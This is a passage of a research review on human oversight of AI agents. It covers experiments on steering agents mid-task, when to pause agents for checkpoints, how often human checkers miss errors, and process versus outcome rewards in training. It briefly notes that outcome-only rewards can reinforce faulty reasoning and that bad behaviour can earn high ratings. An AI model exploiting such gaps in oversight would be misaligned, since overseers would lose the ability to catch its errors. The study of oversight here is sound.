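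Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, found a similar pattern with a different tool. They first examined 96 records of web agents at work and judged that only about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. Their tool picks out the web pages behind an answer and reopens them with the agent's filters and searches in place. In a test with 14 participants, the average time to reach a correct answer fell from 168 seconds without the tool to 130 with it, and confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with the tool and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

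*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 25 people in each of five groups. Participants judged an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

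| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces made people more willing to accept right answers and hardly changed how often they accepted wrong ones, roughly as the new Magentic-UI interface did. Palod and colleagues conclude that the traces persuade people without informing them, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. Showing arguments for and against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, from 53% to 47%, but the groups were so small that the 6-point drop could be chance.

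Seeing an AI's reasoning can also lead people to rely less on their own knowledge. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they didn't see its reasoning and 81.7% when they saw an extensive version. A manager who knows about a one-time order could likewise give that knowledge too little weight if the agent's forecast comes with a persuasive explanation.

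### When the right answer changes along the way

Participants in the first Magentic-UI study often worked out what they wanted only after the agent had started. Some added dishes after seeing the menu. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. One participant saw that the agent had found five of six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough".

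Judging only the final answer works badly for such changes. If the agent has used weekday prices and the user now wants weekend prices, refusing the answer discards a calculation that needs only a new price, and approving it keeps the wrong figure. Several participants asked for a third option besides approving and refusing an action. Others wanted to return to an earlier step, change it and let the agent continue from there. In the third study, three participants disagreed with the agent's assumptions and would have changed them if the task had been their own.

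The second and third studies used questions with fixed answers, so they leave out the cases where being able to change the work would probably matter most. A user who asks for weekend prices may be clarifying a request that was too vague for the agent to know which price to use, rather than correcting an error. A detection rate wouldn't measure this benefit of steering.

Steering early may also prevent errors without making people better at catching the rest. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not comparably improve people's success at intervening once a problematic action was visible.

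## Correcting an agent in the middle of a task

Magentic-UI's users could change both the plan and the actions in the same session, so the study couldn't show which kind of control helped. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) separated the two. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and had each give an agent six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The results cover 248 of the 347 recruits, because they excluded anyone who failed an attention check and four people whose plans were mostly poor.

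### Control of the plan, the actions or both

The agent first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into a single action, such as booking a flight. Participants were split into four groups. The first could only watch. The second could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. The third saw each action before the agent carried it out and could approve it, ask for a different one or enter the right one by hand. They could also have the agent redo a step. The fourth could both edit the plan and control the actions. Nobody could go back to the plan once the agent had started to act.

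The researchers used the agent's own errors instead of planting them. They picked three tasks for which the agent's plan was flawed and three for which it was right, although the agent carried out one of the right plans incorrectly. The table gives the share of participants whose task ended correctly.

| Task | Agent's weakness | No control | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
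| 1. Buy euros, then sell dollars | Puts both trades in one step, so makes only the first | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| 2. Pay a credit card bill | Never looks up the full card number | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| 3. Book a TV repair | Adds a last step that matches no available action | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| 4. Change a weekday alarm | None | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| 5. Book flights there and back | None | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
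| 6. Plan a trip to Japan | Picks an itinerary that doesn't fit the request | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

People with both kinds of control did 2 percentage points better than people with none. A rough 95% interval runs from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so there is no clear sign that steering improved results overall.

Intervening helped when the type of control suited the error. In the currency task, the missing trade needed its own step in the plan, so everyone who could change only the actions failed. In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but people who saw the agent choose an itinerary could object, and success rose from 6% to 23%. The gains in both tasks were statistically significant.

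Most people who had the control needed to fix the error still didn't fix it. About nine in ten of those who could edit the currency plan didn't get both trades made, even though a tutorial had taught them that each main step produces one action. In the Japan task, 77% of those who controlled only the actions ended up with the wrong trip.

### Edits that spoiled sound plans

He and colleagues rated every plan from 1 to 5. The agent's plans averaged 3.8 before people edited them and 3.6 or 3.7 afterward. Editing raised the currency plan's average from 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4 but lowered the averages of all three plans that had been perfect.

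The alarm task shows the damage most clearly. The user wants an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except on Thursday, when it should ring at 8:00 p.m. The agent's plan correctly sets the weekday alarm, cancels Thursday's and sets a new one. When people could edit only the plan, success fell from 95% to 75%. They lost about a fifth of the runs that would have succeeded, more than the 17% that cancelled steering's advantage in the simple repair model. The plan is easy to damage because, for example, deleting the step that cancels Thursday's morning alarm leaves two alarms on that day.

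A second analysis left out every plan that users had made worse. Success on the alarm task then returned to 94%, which suggests that bad edits caused nearly all of the loss. But leaving those plans out also makes steering look more effective than it is, and a company deciding whether to let its staff edit plans has to count the ones they make worse. The exclusion raised the success rate for people with full control from 56% to 58%.

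Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times but split steps, the repair that the currency plan needed, only 126 times. Some may have edited a sound plan because they were given editing tools and thought they were expected to use them.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones. A stronger agent would write sound plans more often, so people would have fewer flaws to fix and more chances to make a good plan worse. It might also cope better with a clumsy edit. The rule of one action per step is also specific to this experiment, so the 20-point loss shows that steering can do harm but is not an estimate of its effect today.

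### Doubting a result and putting it right

No group could formally refuse the work, but the researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to give a correct outcome. Answering "no" is close to a veto, so the answers give a rough idea of how well people would have done with one.

Among the participants who couldn't edit the plan, an average of 13% distrusted the flawed plans and 13% distrusted the sound ones, which makes d′ zero. The credit card plan was flawed but usually worked, so trusting it was reasonable. Excluding it lowers the average for flawed plans only to 11%. The plans were tidy and covered most of what the user had asked for, and one participant found no "space for improvement".

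People judged the execution much better than the plan. When participants had no control in the currency task, the agent always made only one of the two trades, and 48% of those participants said they didn't trust the execution. In the alarm and flight tasks, where nearly every run succeeded, at most about 11% wrongly said the same. The currency plan looked complete because it mentioned both trades, but once the agent had acted, anyone who compared the result with the request could see that one was missing.

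That 48% compares with the 10% who got both trades made when they could edit the plan, so on this task far more people could tell that the outcome was wrong than could prevent the error beforehand. This is the experiment's closest comparison of the two forms of oversight, and it favours judging the outcome. But it covers only one task, and participants risked nothing by saying "no" to a question about trust. Rejecting the outcome would also have left the user with euros already bought and dollars still unsold.

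Being able to steer didn't make people's trust more accurate. Their trust in the plan was right about half the time in all four groups, and their trust in the execution was right 64% to 66% of the time. People who steered found the work more demanding and felt less confident about the stage they controlled. This might have been useful if their confidence had dropped most when the agent was wrong, but the trust figures show no sign of that.

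Checking a plan also doesn't catch mistakes the agent makes afterwards. Of 717 runs that had a perfect plan, 235 still ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of those failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail of it wrong, and in most of the rest it failed to produce a valid action.

### A spreadsheet agent that pauses at each decision

Participants in "Plan-Then-Execute" had to edit the plan before they could see what their edits would do. An agent that shows the effect of each step as it goes might avoid that problem. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues built one for Microsoft Excel, called Pista (*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, 2026).

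Before it begins, Pista lists its assumptions about what the user wants, such as how to treat missing values, and the user can correct them. It then pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees an explanation, the formula and the cells it uses. She can ask a question or edit just that step. If the edit affects later steps, Pista redoes them on a separate branch and keeps the original so she can compare the two.

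The branches resulted from an earlier trial with eight people. Five of them hesitated to edit because they couldn't predict how a change would affect later steps. Their caution was sensible, given what happened to the alarm plan.

In the main study, 16 participants each did two financial tasks, one with Pista and one with a version of Pista without these features. Each task had five requirements, such as calculating weighted revenue from probabilities on another sheet, or removing duplicates even if their capitalization differed.

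| Average per participant | Pista | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Issues detected in the session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Relevant points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The clearest improvement was in understanding. After each task, participants explained aloud what the agent had done and why, and the researchers counted how often they mentioned a step, reason, formula, mistake or particular cell. The increase in these mentions was statistically significant (p = 0.015). However, Pista had just shown its users the formulas and explained them, and people can repeat a formula without knowing whether it is the right one.

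Pista also made corrections easier: prompts averaged 13 words, compared with 28 for the ordinary agent. Many people avoided re-prompting the ordinary agent because they feared it would redo everything and break parts that already worked. One participant had to describe the whole price calculation again to the ordinary agent, but with Pista only had to say which orders the formula should cover.

### Would a later review have missed the errors?

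Sabouri and colleagues claim that Pista's users caught errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. They conclude that meaningful oversight depends on people taking part in decisions as the agent makes them, rather than on better review of its output.

The figures are too weak to support that conclusion. Across 16 sessions, the average was 34 issues with Pista and 28 with the ordinary agent, and the researchers report no significance test for the difference. The count also includes issues that the tool flagged on its own. Nobody planted the errors, so there is no detection rate, and the researchers didn't count the correct steps that users wrongly changed.

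The finished spreadsheets scored almost the same with either agent, and about half of the requirements remained unmet. But the study was small, and scores varied so much between participants that the true difference in requirements met could be as large as roughly 25 percentage points in either direction. The study could easily have missed a real benefit or real harm.

The claim therefore rests mainly on what participants said. One recalled that the step-by-step account brought up a formatting decision they wouldn't have thought to check. Five said the list of requirements exposed discrepancies they would otherwise have missed. These accounts are plausible, but someone who finds an error one way can't easily know whether they would have found it another way. A list of requirements can also accompany finished work, as the specification did in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.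 If the list was what helped, that would support giving reviewers better information as much as it would support steering.

People using the ordinary agent could also correct its work by sending new prompts after seeing it, and they sent four per session on average. Pista let people make corrections sooner and in smaller pieces. A third group that could only accept or reject the finished spreadsheet would have tested the claim more directly.

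Pista may even have led some people to check less carefully. One participant trusted it more than the ordinary agent and "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Sabouri and colleagues argue that this trust is well founded because people had watched the work take shape. But extra trust is justified only if the work is more often right, and the success rates barely differed. One remark doesn't establish a pattern, though the pair programmers also tested their finished system less carefully.

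### What people do when an agent gets stuck

Working researchers steer agents for weeks at a time on projects they know well. In *Atria Dawn*, Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026) examined how their own team used agents while building a language model. They collected 769 task records from 56 people and asked these people to recall the most consequential difficulty in each task. The answers for 588 tasks show how work resumed after that difficulty.

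| What resolved the difficulty | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| A person added context or clarified the request | 35.2% |
| A person diagnosed the problem or changed the method | 34.7% |
| A person edited part of the work | 3.2% |
| A person took over | 0.7% |
| Other human help, such as arranging resources | 2.2% |
| The agent recovered by itself | 23.0% |
| Nothing resolved it | 1.0% |

People in this team told the agent what it needed to know, or what to try, about eighteen times as often as they did any of the work themselves. When they objected to finished work, they usually had the agent correct it. In 354 of 627 tasks the agent's main output needed substantial changes, and in three quarters of those the agent made the changes after feedback from a person. People discarded only 1% of outputs.

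Missing technical context and corrections were also the most common reasons users interrupted Anthropic's coding agent, according to the company's records. This helps explain why steering had so little effect in the experiments. People paying a stranger's credit card bill had read the same instructions as the agent and had nothing to add.

But these records are a poor guide to subtle failures. People could recall only the difficulties they had noticed, so the 1% that remained unresolved is weak evidence of how many errors went undetected. They may also remember their own help better than the times an agent recovered without it. And a difficulty can count as resolved because the work continued, even if the advice was wrong.

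Steering may also be getting harder. Over four weeks in August and early September 2026, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11 to 28.5 among 22 members of the team. Someone who steps in now has more work to review before she can tell what went wrong.

### Interventions in longer tasks

Guo and colleagues say their results agree with a figure from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI found that over half of its researchers' successful 4-to-8-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention, and took this as a sign that agents still need a lot of steering.

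Guo and colleagues quote the figure correctly, but it measures something different from their own. The 4 to 8 hours are an estimate of how long a person would need for the task, not how long the agent ran. An AI classifier labeled which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The figure also counts all interventions equally, whether a person supplied a crucial diagnosis or changed their mind.

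A figure about successful tasks also cannot establish that the interventions caused the success. Suppose people stepped in during 60 of 100 successful tasks and 60 of 100 failed ones. Most successes would have involved a person, but tasks with an intervention would have succeeded no more often than tasks without one. OpenAI could measure the effect of interventions by letting people steer a random half of similar tasks and comparing the results with the other half.

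In November, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The other 54% can include tasks that people rescued as well as tasks that failed, so the figure doesn't show how often steering worked. It also averages over large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Someone supervising both would do better to spend her time on the coding.

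### Which errors are worth catching early

The case for steering is strongest when the user has information the agent can't get. The manager who remembers the one-time order can correct the sales forecast with a single remark. She doesn't have to find a flaw in the agent's reasoning, which may have been sound given the information it had. Judging by the field records, this kind of help seems common. Neither experiment was designed to test it, so both may underestimate how much steering helps people who know their own work.

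Without such knowledge, the user needs to see the error at the step where it happens. A formula that looks up prices in the wrong column is easiest to spot when the agent shows it, before the results are added into a plausible total. Even then, people have to compare the step with what they asked for, which most participants in the Japan task apparently failed to do.

Other errors, such as the missing currency trade, are hard to see in the plan and much easier to see in the outcome. Controlling the plan alone therefore protects against only some errors, and a person who has approved each step still has reason to check the result.

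Letting people see what an edit does before they commit to it might reduce the damage. He and colleagues suggest showing the action that each step of a plan will produce, or having the agent do a trial run so that the user can review the plan and result together before deciding whether to step in. Pista's branches similarly let a user return to the original if she dislikes the effect of her edit. In the alarm task, she could have compared the two sets of alarms and kept the agent's version. Neither study measured how many bad edits people would undo this way. A trial run also needs a safe copy of whatever the agent will change, which is easy to provide for a spreadsheet but harder for a currency trade.

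## How often an agent should stop to be checked

Pista pauses whenever it makes a choice that affects later steps. In a task with hundreds of steps, such pauses could take longer than the work itself. But if a person checks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything the agent builds on it. Most developers keep runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculate where the agent should stop to finish the work correctly in the least time.

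### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks, such as booking a hotel, filling a grocery cart and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. In four of the tasks, participants checked the work only after the agent had finished. If the result seemed wrong, they usually read through the steps from the start until they found the first bad one. They then told the agent what to fix, and it had to redo that step and everything after it. Zhou and colleagues call this sequence confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo.

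Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end, but six said that being free to take over at any moment left them unsure when to look. At a checkpoint, the agent stops and asks, so people don't have to decide when to look.

### The expected time of a schedule

Call the work after i steps state i. Step m succeeds with probability pₘ if everything before it was right, and once a step has gone wrong, every later state counts as wrong. There are four time costs:

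- c, the time a person needs to confirm whether the current state is right
- d, the time to inspect one step while looking for the error
- f, the time to tell the agent how to fix it
- r, the time the agent needs to redo one step

Let V(i) be the expected time still needed from a confirmed state i under the best schedule. If the next stop is at state j, the expected time is

T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i)d + f + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)],

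where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. In words, the person always pays for one confirmation. If all is well, the agent carries on from j. Otherwise she inspects the steps up to the first error and explains the fix, the agent redoes the work from there, and they continue from the last good state. The formula leaves out the agent's first run through the steps, which takes equally long under any schedule.

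V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all possible next stops, so finding it requires the values for later states. Zhou and colleagues therefore work backwards from the end of the task. There must be a check at the end, so with one step left there is only one option. With two steps left there are two options, and the value just calculated is enough to compare them. A 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules, but this method takes 136 calculations.

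### Two steps, worked through

Suppose a task has two steps, each with a success probability of 0.8, and c, d and r all equal 1. The algorithm leaves out correction time f because people have to fix every error no matter when they find it. In this example, both schedules need half a correction on average.

With one step left, the person confirms, and in 20% of cases she diagnoses the error, the agent redoes the step and they are back where they were:

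V(1) = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + V(1)), so V(1) = 1.4 / 0.8 = 1.75.

If she checks after each step, the first check leads to the second step in 80% of cases and to a repeat in the rest:

T = 1 + 0.8 × 1.75 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + T), so T = 2.8 / 0.8 = 3.5.

If she checks only at the end, the first step is wrong with probability 0.2, which costs one inspection and two redone steps. The first error is in the second step with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which costs two inspections and one redone step:

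T = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + T) + 0.16 × (2 + 1 + 1.75), so T = 2.36 / 0.8 = 2.95.

One check at the end is faster. With a success probability of 0.5, V(1) rises to 4. Checking after each step then takes (1 + 2 + 1) / 0.5 = 8 units, and checking at the end takes (1 + 1.5 + 1.75) / 0.5 = 8.5.

| Success probability per step | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
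| 0.62 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.80 | 2.95 | 3.5 |
| 0.95 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

If the only goal is to save time, a more reliable agent should therefore stop less often. In longer tasks, intermediate checks are worthwhile even at higher success rates, because there is more work to lose. For a simulated 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues found that the fastest schedule had a check at nearly every step when the agent succeeded at 70% of steps or fewer, but only a final check when it succeeded at 99%.

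### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent, whose speed and errors the researchers could set in advance. Its tasks were filling a shopping cart (8 steps), editing an image (12 steps) and cooking in the video game Overcooked (16 steps). The errors copied real failures, such as not replacing an out-of-stock item. Each person supervised every task twice, once with a single check at the end and once with the calculated checkpoints.

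Intermediate checks cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

The agent's execution took up 78% of the total time, while people spent 13% on confirmation and 9% on diagnosis. With intermediate checks, diagnosis and redoing work took less time but confirmation took more, so the result mainly shows that the task finished sooner. It's less clear how much of people's attention the schedule saved.

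Every pair of trials that Zhou and colleagues compared contained an error. At the success rates they assumed, 87.5% to 93% per step, about a third of runs would contain no errors, and extra checks would only add time. Other runs would contain several errors, which would make extra checks more useful. In simulations with random errors, the calculated schedule was slightly faster than the best schedule with randomly placed checks.

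Zhou and colleagues report no detection rate, so the test doesn't show whether people detected more errors. In the survey afterwards, 81% of participants agreed that intermediate checks reduced errors, but that is only their opinion. Participants also sometimes misjudged where checks were needed. Many thought the shopping task was trivial and wanted fewer checks there, although agents often failed at it.

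### Longer runs between checks

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a simple rule for long tasks. The rule assumes that the checker is perfect and that the agent redoes every step since the last checkpoint if any of them contains an error. If each step goes wrong with a small probability ε and a check takes as much work as c steps, the best interval between checks is roughly √(c/ε) steps.

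Suppose a check takes as much work as four steps. At an error rate of 1% per step, the exact formula gives a check about every 18 steps. If the error rate falls to a quarter of that, the interval only doubles, to about 38. Zhao and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-6 Astra on 16-step chains of arithmetic, using a program as the checker and counting each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work. Of the intervals they measured, those that required the least total work were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as they had forecast.

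Checks at longer intervals are also less likely to find an error. In the example, about 17% of checks find one at the higher error rate, but only 9% do at the lower rate. People become less careful as they see more permission prompts, so a schedule that is right for a perfect checker may give a human little reason to stay alert.

An average error rate can also hide differences that affect when checks should happen. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a task with four unreliable steps in the middle, the best schedule put more checks there. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. For the systems to reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

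An early error is more likely to spoil the rest of the work for some agents than for others. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Coding agents still often recovered, because feedback from their environment exposed mistakes they had overlooked. Agents that operate a computer's screen and mouse tended to notice their errors but fail to recover. An early check helps less if the agent would have recovered anyway. This may help explain why, in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), an AI verifier that compared possible actions at every step raised a coding agent's success rate only from 75.5% to 76.2% at best, at more than twice the cost.

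### When people look and miss the error

Zhou and colleagues assume that anyone who looks at a wrong state recognises it as wrong, but in their preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these involved ambiguous hotel choices. In the other three, all in Overcooked, participants noticed that something was wrong but couldn't find the first wrong step, so they had enough information to reject the work but not to repair it.

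Five in 40 is also a poor estimate of how often people miss subtle failures, because the researchers didn't plant any and many of the agents' errors were obvious. People missed a much larger share in the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and in "Looks Fine to Me".

Recognising an error at a checkpoint may also take a different skill from explaining a known failure. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested AI models as supervisors of simulated back-office work. In one version, the model read a complete run, knew that it had failed and could replace any one action. In the live version, it followed 87 runs, 25 of which would succeed, and could replace one action just before an irreversible step such as a refund. The agent then continued, to show whether the change helped. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing known failures but the worst of five live supervisors, scoring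 14.5 points lower live than it did with known failures on the same runs. Part of that gap may come from the narrower choice of where to step in.

Zhou and colleagues don't calculate what happens when people miss errors, but the two-step example extends to that case. Suppose each step still succeeds with probability 0.8, each check detects a wrong state 60% of the time, there are no false alarms, and a person who notices an error can find the first wrong step. Without any check, 36% of the finished work would be wrong.

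With one check at the end, the probability that a step goes wrong and the person misses the error is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The probability that it goes wrong and the person catches the error, so the agent tries again, is 0.12. A step therefore ends up wrong with probability 0.08 / (1 − 0.12) = 9.1%, and at least one of the two steps is wrong in 1 − 0.909² = 17.4% of cases.

With a check after each step, an error in the first step can face two looks. If these are independent chances to notice it, both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The probability u that the finished work is wrong is then

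u = 0.8 × 0.091 + 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.84 × u, so u = 12.6%.

The extra check doesn't help if the reviewer has the same blind spot both times. It also won't lead her to fix an error in the first step if she has already approved that step and looks for the cause of later problems only in the second.

| Checks | Finished work that is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| One look at the end | 17.4% |
| A look after each step, independent chances | 12.6% |
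| A look after each step, same blind spot | 17.4% |
| A look after each step, first step never reopened | 17.4% |
| Two independent looks at the end | 7.5% |

Two checks at the end work best because each covers both steps, while a check after the first step can't reveal an error in the second. That advantage depends on errors being as visible at the end as when the agent made them. Suppose the reviewer never reopens an approved step but detects 80% of first-step errors at the first stop. The share of wrong work then falls to 13.4%. If she detects only 30% there, because the problem shows up mainly in the result, the share rises to 22.6%, and a single check at the end would be better.

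Missed errors also make checking look faster, but a faster schedule is only an improvement if the work is at least as good. With a detection rate of 60%, one check at the end takes 2.03 units on average, down from 2.95 with perfect detection, because missed errors take no repair time.

Extra checks also give people more opportunities to reject sound work. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for a rule that lets the agent continue only if every check accepts the step. If 20% of steps are wrong, and each independent check catches 60% of them but wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, then 9.5% of accepted steps are wrong after one check and 4.2% after two. But with two checks, the agent would have to redo nearly 10% of its sound steps.

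### Is a second look a new chance?

Showing people the same display twice can help distinguish random misses from repeatable ones. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) asked people to find a letter T among many Ls and showed them each display twice without telling them. When all the letters were clearly visible, misses were almost entirely random, so a person who missed a T the first time was hardly more likely than usual to miss it again. When some letters were faint, people missed many of the same Ts both times.

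If P₁ and P₂ are the shares missed on the first and second showing, and P₁₂ is the share missed both times, the share that a person reliably overlooks is

(P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂).

A company could apply this formula to its reviewers by planting the same defects twice, some weeks apart. If a reviewer missed 40% of the defects each time and 30% both times, she would always miss 28% of them and would miss about 17% of the others by chance on each look. More looks would help her catch only the defects she misses by chance.

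A reviewer won't see what she has overlooked unless something changes. Li and colleagues tried to spread people's attention by moving a dot or a square around a display of letters, but neither reduced misses. Drawing a box around every letter did, mainly because it revealed faint letters that people had been overlooking. A list of the agent's assumptions might similarly help a reviewer notice ones she would never have thought to question, though an experiment with letters can't establish that.

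Many cases will lie between pure chance and a fixed blind spot. Engineers who study human error in nuclear plants use a formula for such cases, and *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives it in a general form. If someone normally fails with probability k, the probability that they fail again after a first failure is a + (1 − a)k, where a ranges from 0 if the failures are independent to 1 if they are completely dependent. In the two-step example, setting a to one half makes 15.0% of the finished work wrong, about midway between 12.6% and 17.4%. The standard values of a have been used for over four decades without a documented basis. Yang and Park's estimates for eight pairs of operator actions ranged from about 0.2 to 1, but each is based on only one or two cases in which both actions failed.

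Hospitals have long relied on double-checks, but their experience suggests that these are rarely independent. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021) observed 298 nurses on children's wards. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* summarises their results and reports that nurses did more than 90% of the double-checks, but only about 1% of checks were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

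Even a check that covers the right step can fail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, and in 14 of them the nurses had checked the step containing the error and passed it as correct. In a randomised simulation trial, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), independent double-checking improved error detection among experienced nurses but not among those early in their careers, and it took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

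The person who checks an agent's work at one stop is usually the same one who approved the last stop, which makes an independent check even harder to get. In *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, asking people to respond to the same picture a second time did not reduce their misses, apparently because they didn't take the second search seriously. Zhou and colleagues' participants took 38% less time per confirmation when there were intermediate checks, since they had to consider only the most recent steps. This makes each check easier, but it also means that people seldom look again at a mistake in a step they approved. The procedure for diagnosis has the same weakness, because it starts from the last state the person approved.

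Designers could let people search further back than the last approval, but the agent would have to keep earlier versions of its work. Supercomputers face a similar problem when an error corrupts data without stopping the program, because the system may save the corrupted data as a good copy. If there is room for only a few copies, frequent saving can overwrite the last good one before anyone discovers the error. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) found that saving at the rate that wastes the least time can make the risk of an unrecoverable error too high, so it is often better to save less frequently.

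## Rewarding answers or rewarding steps in training

Correcting a step mid-task improves one piece of work, while feedback during training changes how a model handles every later task, so an overseer's good judgments and mistakes both affect more work. Developers can base this feedback on the final result (outcome supervision) or on the individual steps (process supervision). Either way, they usually turn it into a reward, a score that the model is trained to increase.

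### Two mistakes that cancel out

Suppose a shop receives 6 boxes of 8 mugs, and 8 of the mugs are broken. The number of intact mugs is 6 × 8 − 8 = 40. A model writes:

1. There are 5 boxes, so 5 × 8 = 40 mugs arrived.
2. None are broken, so 40 are intact.

Both steps are wrong, but the answer is right. Outcome supervision gives the solution full marks, which makes the model more likely to work this way again. If only 3 mugs were broken, the right answer would be 45, but the same working would still give 40. Under process supervision, a person reads the first step, sees the wrong number of boxes and marks the step down.

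Process supervision also rewards partly correct work. If a model correctly works out that 48 mugs arrived but then writes 48 − 8 = 41, outcome supervision gives it no credit, while process supervision gives it credit for the first step and shows where it went wrong. Process supervision takes more labour, though, because a program can compare the final answer with 40 but a person has to read the steps.

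### Right answers with faulty reasoning

A right answer with faulty reasoning is a subtle failure because checking the final answer doesn't catch it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, counted such failures separately from wrong answers. They trained two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. One saw only five worked solutions and was then rewarded for right final answers, while the other learned to imitate full solutions that people had written.

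Each version produced 96 solutions per problem. The researchers then took the most common final answer or used a reward model to choose one. The reward model was a second model trained to score solutions, using labels on either the final answers or the steps. Human annotators checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each system.

| The model learned from | How the researchers chose the answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
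|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Full solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model with answer labels | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Full solutions | Reward model with answer labels | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Full solutions | Reward model with step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Without a reward model, the two versions got almost the same number of answers wrong. But out of every 100 problems, the version that learned from final answers reached the right answer through faulty reasoning on about 15, compared with about 9 for the other, and checking only the answers would have missed all of these.

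Some of the faults were mild. In a problem about how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days, the model correctly reaches 12 but writes along the way that "there are 2 days in a day". Uesato and colleagues point out that in mathematics, wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. They expect the two kinds of supervision to differ more in other fields, where bad behaviour can produce a highly rated result.

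The figures for faulty reasoning are also rough. The 19.8% becomes 7.9% if both annotators must agree that a step is wrong, and 31.7% if one is enough. The 11.4% likewise ranges from 4.8% to 18.0%. The two versions differed in training method as well as in the target of the feedback, since one learned from rewards and the other by imitation.

More surprisingly, a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right matched human labels on the steps 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. Feedback on answers can therefore teach a model to check steps, at least in mathematics.

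The system could also decline to answer when the reward model's score was low, which works like a veto. Declining 30% of the problems cut the share of wrong answers among the rest from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold reduction. The reduction was only about threefold for the model trained on final answers. A veto may work better on a model that reasons soundly when it is right, because faulty steps are then a more reliable sign of a wrong answer.

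### A better judge of finished solutions

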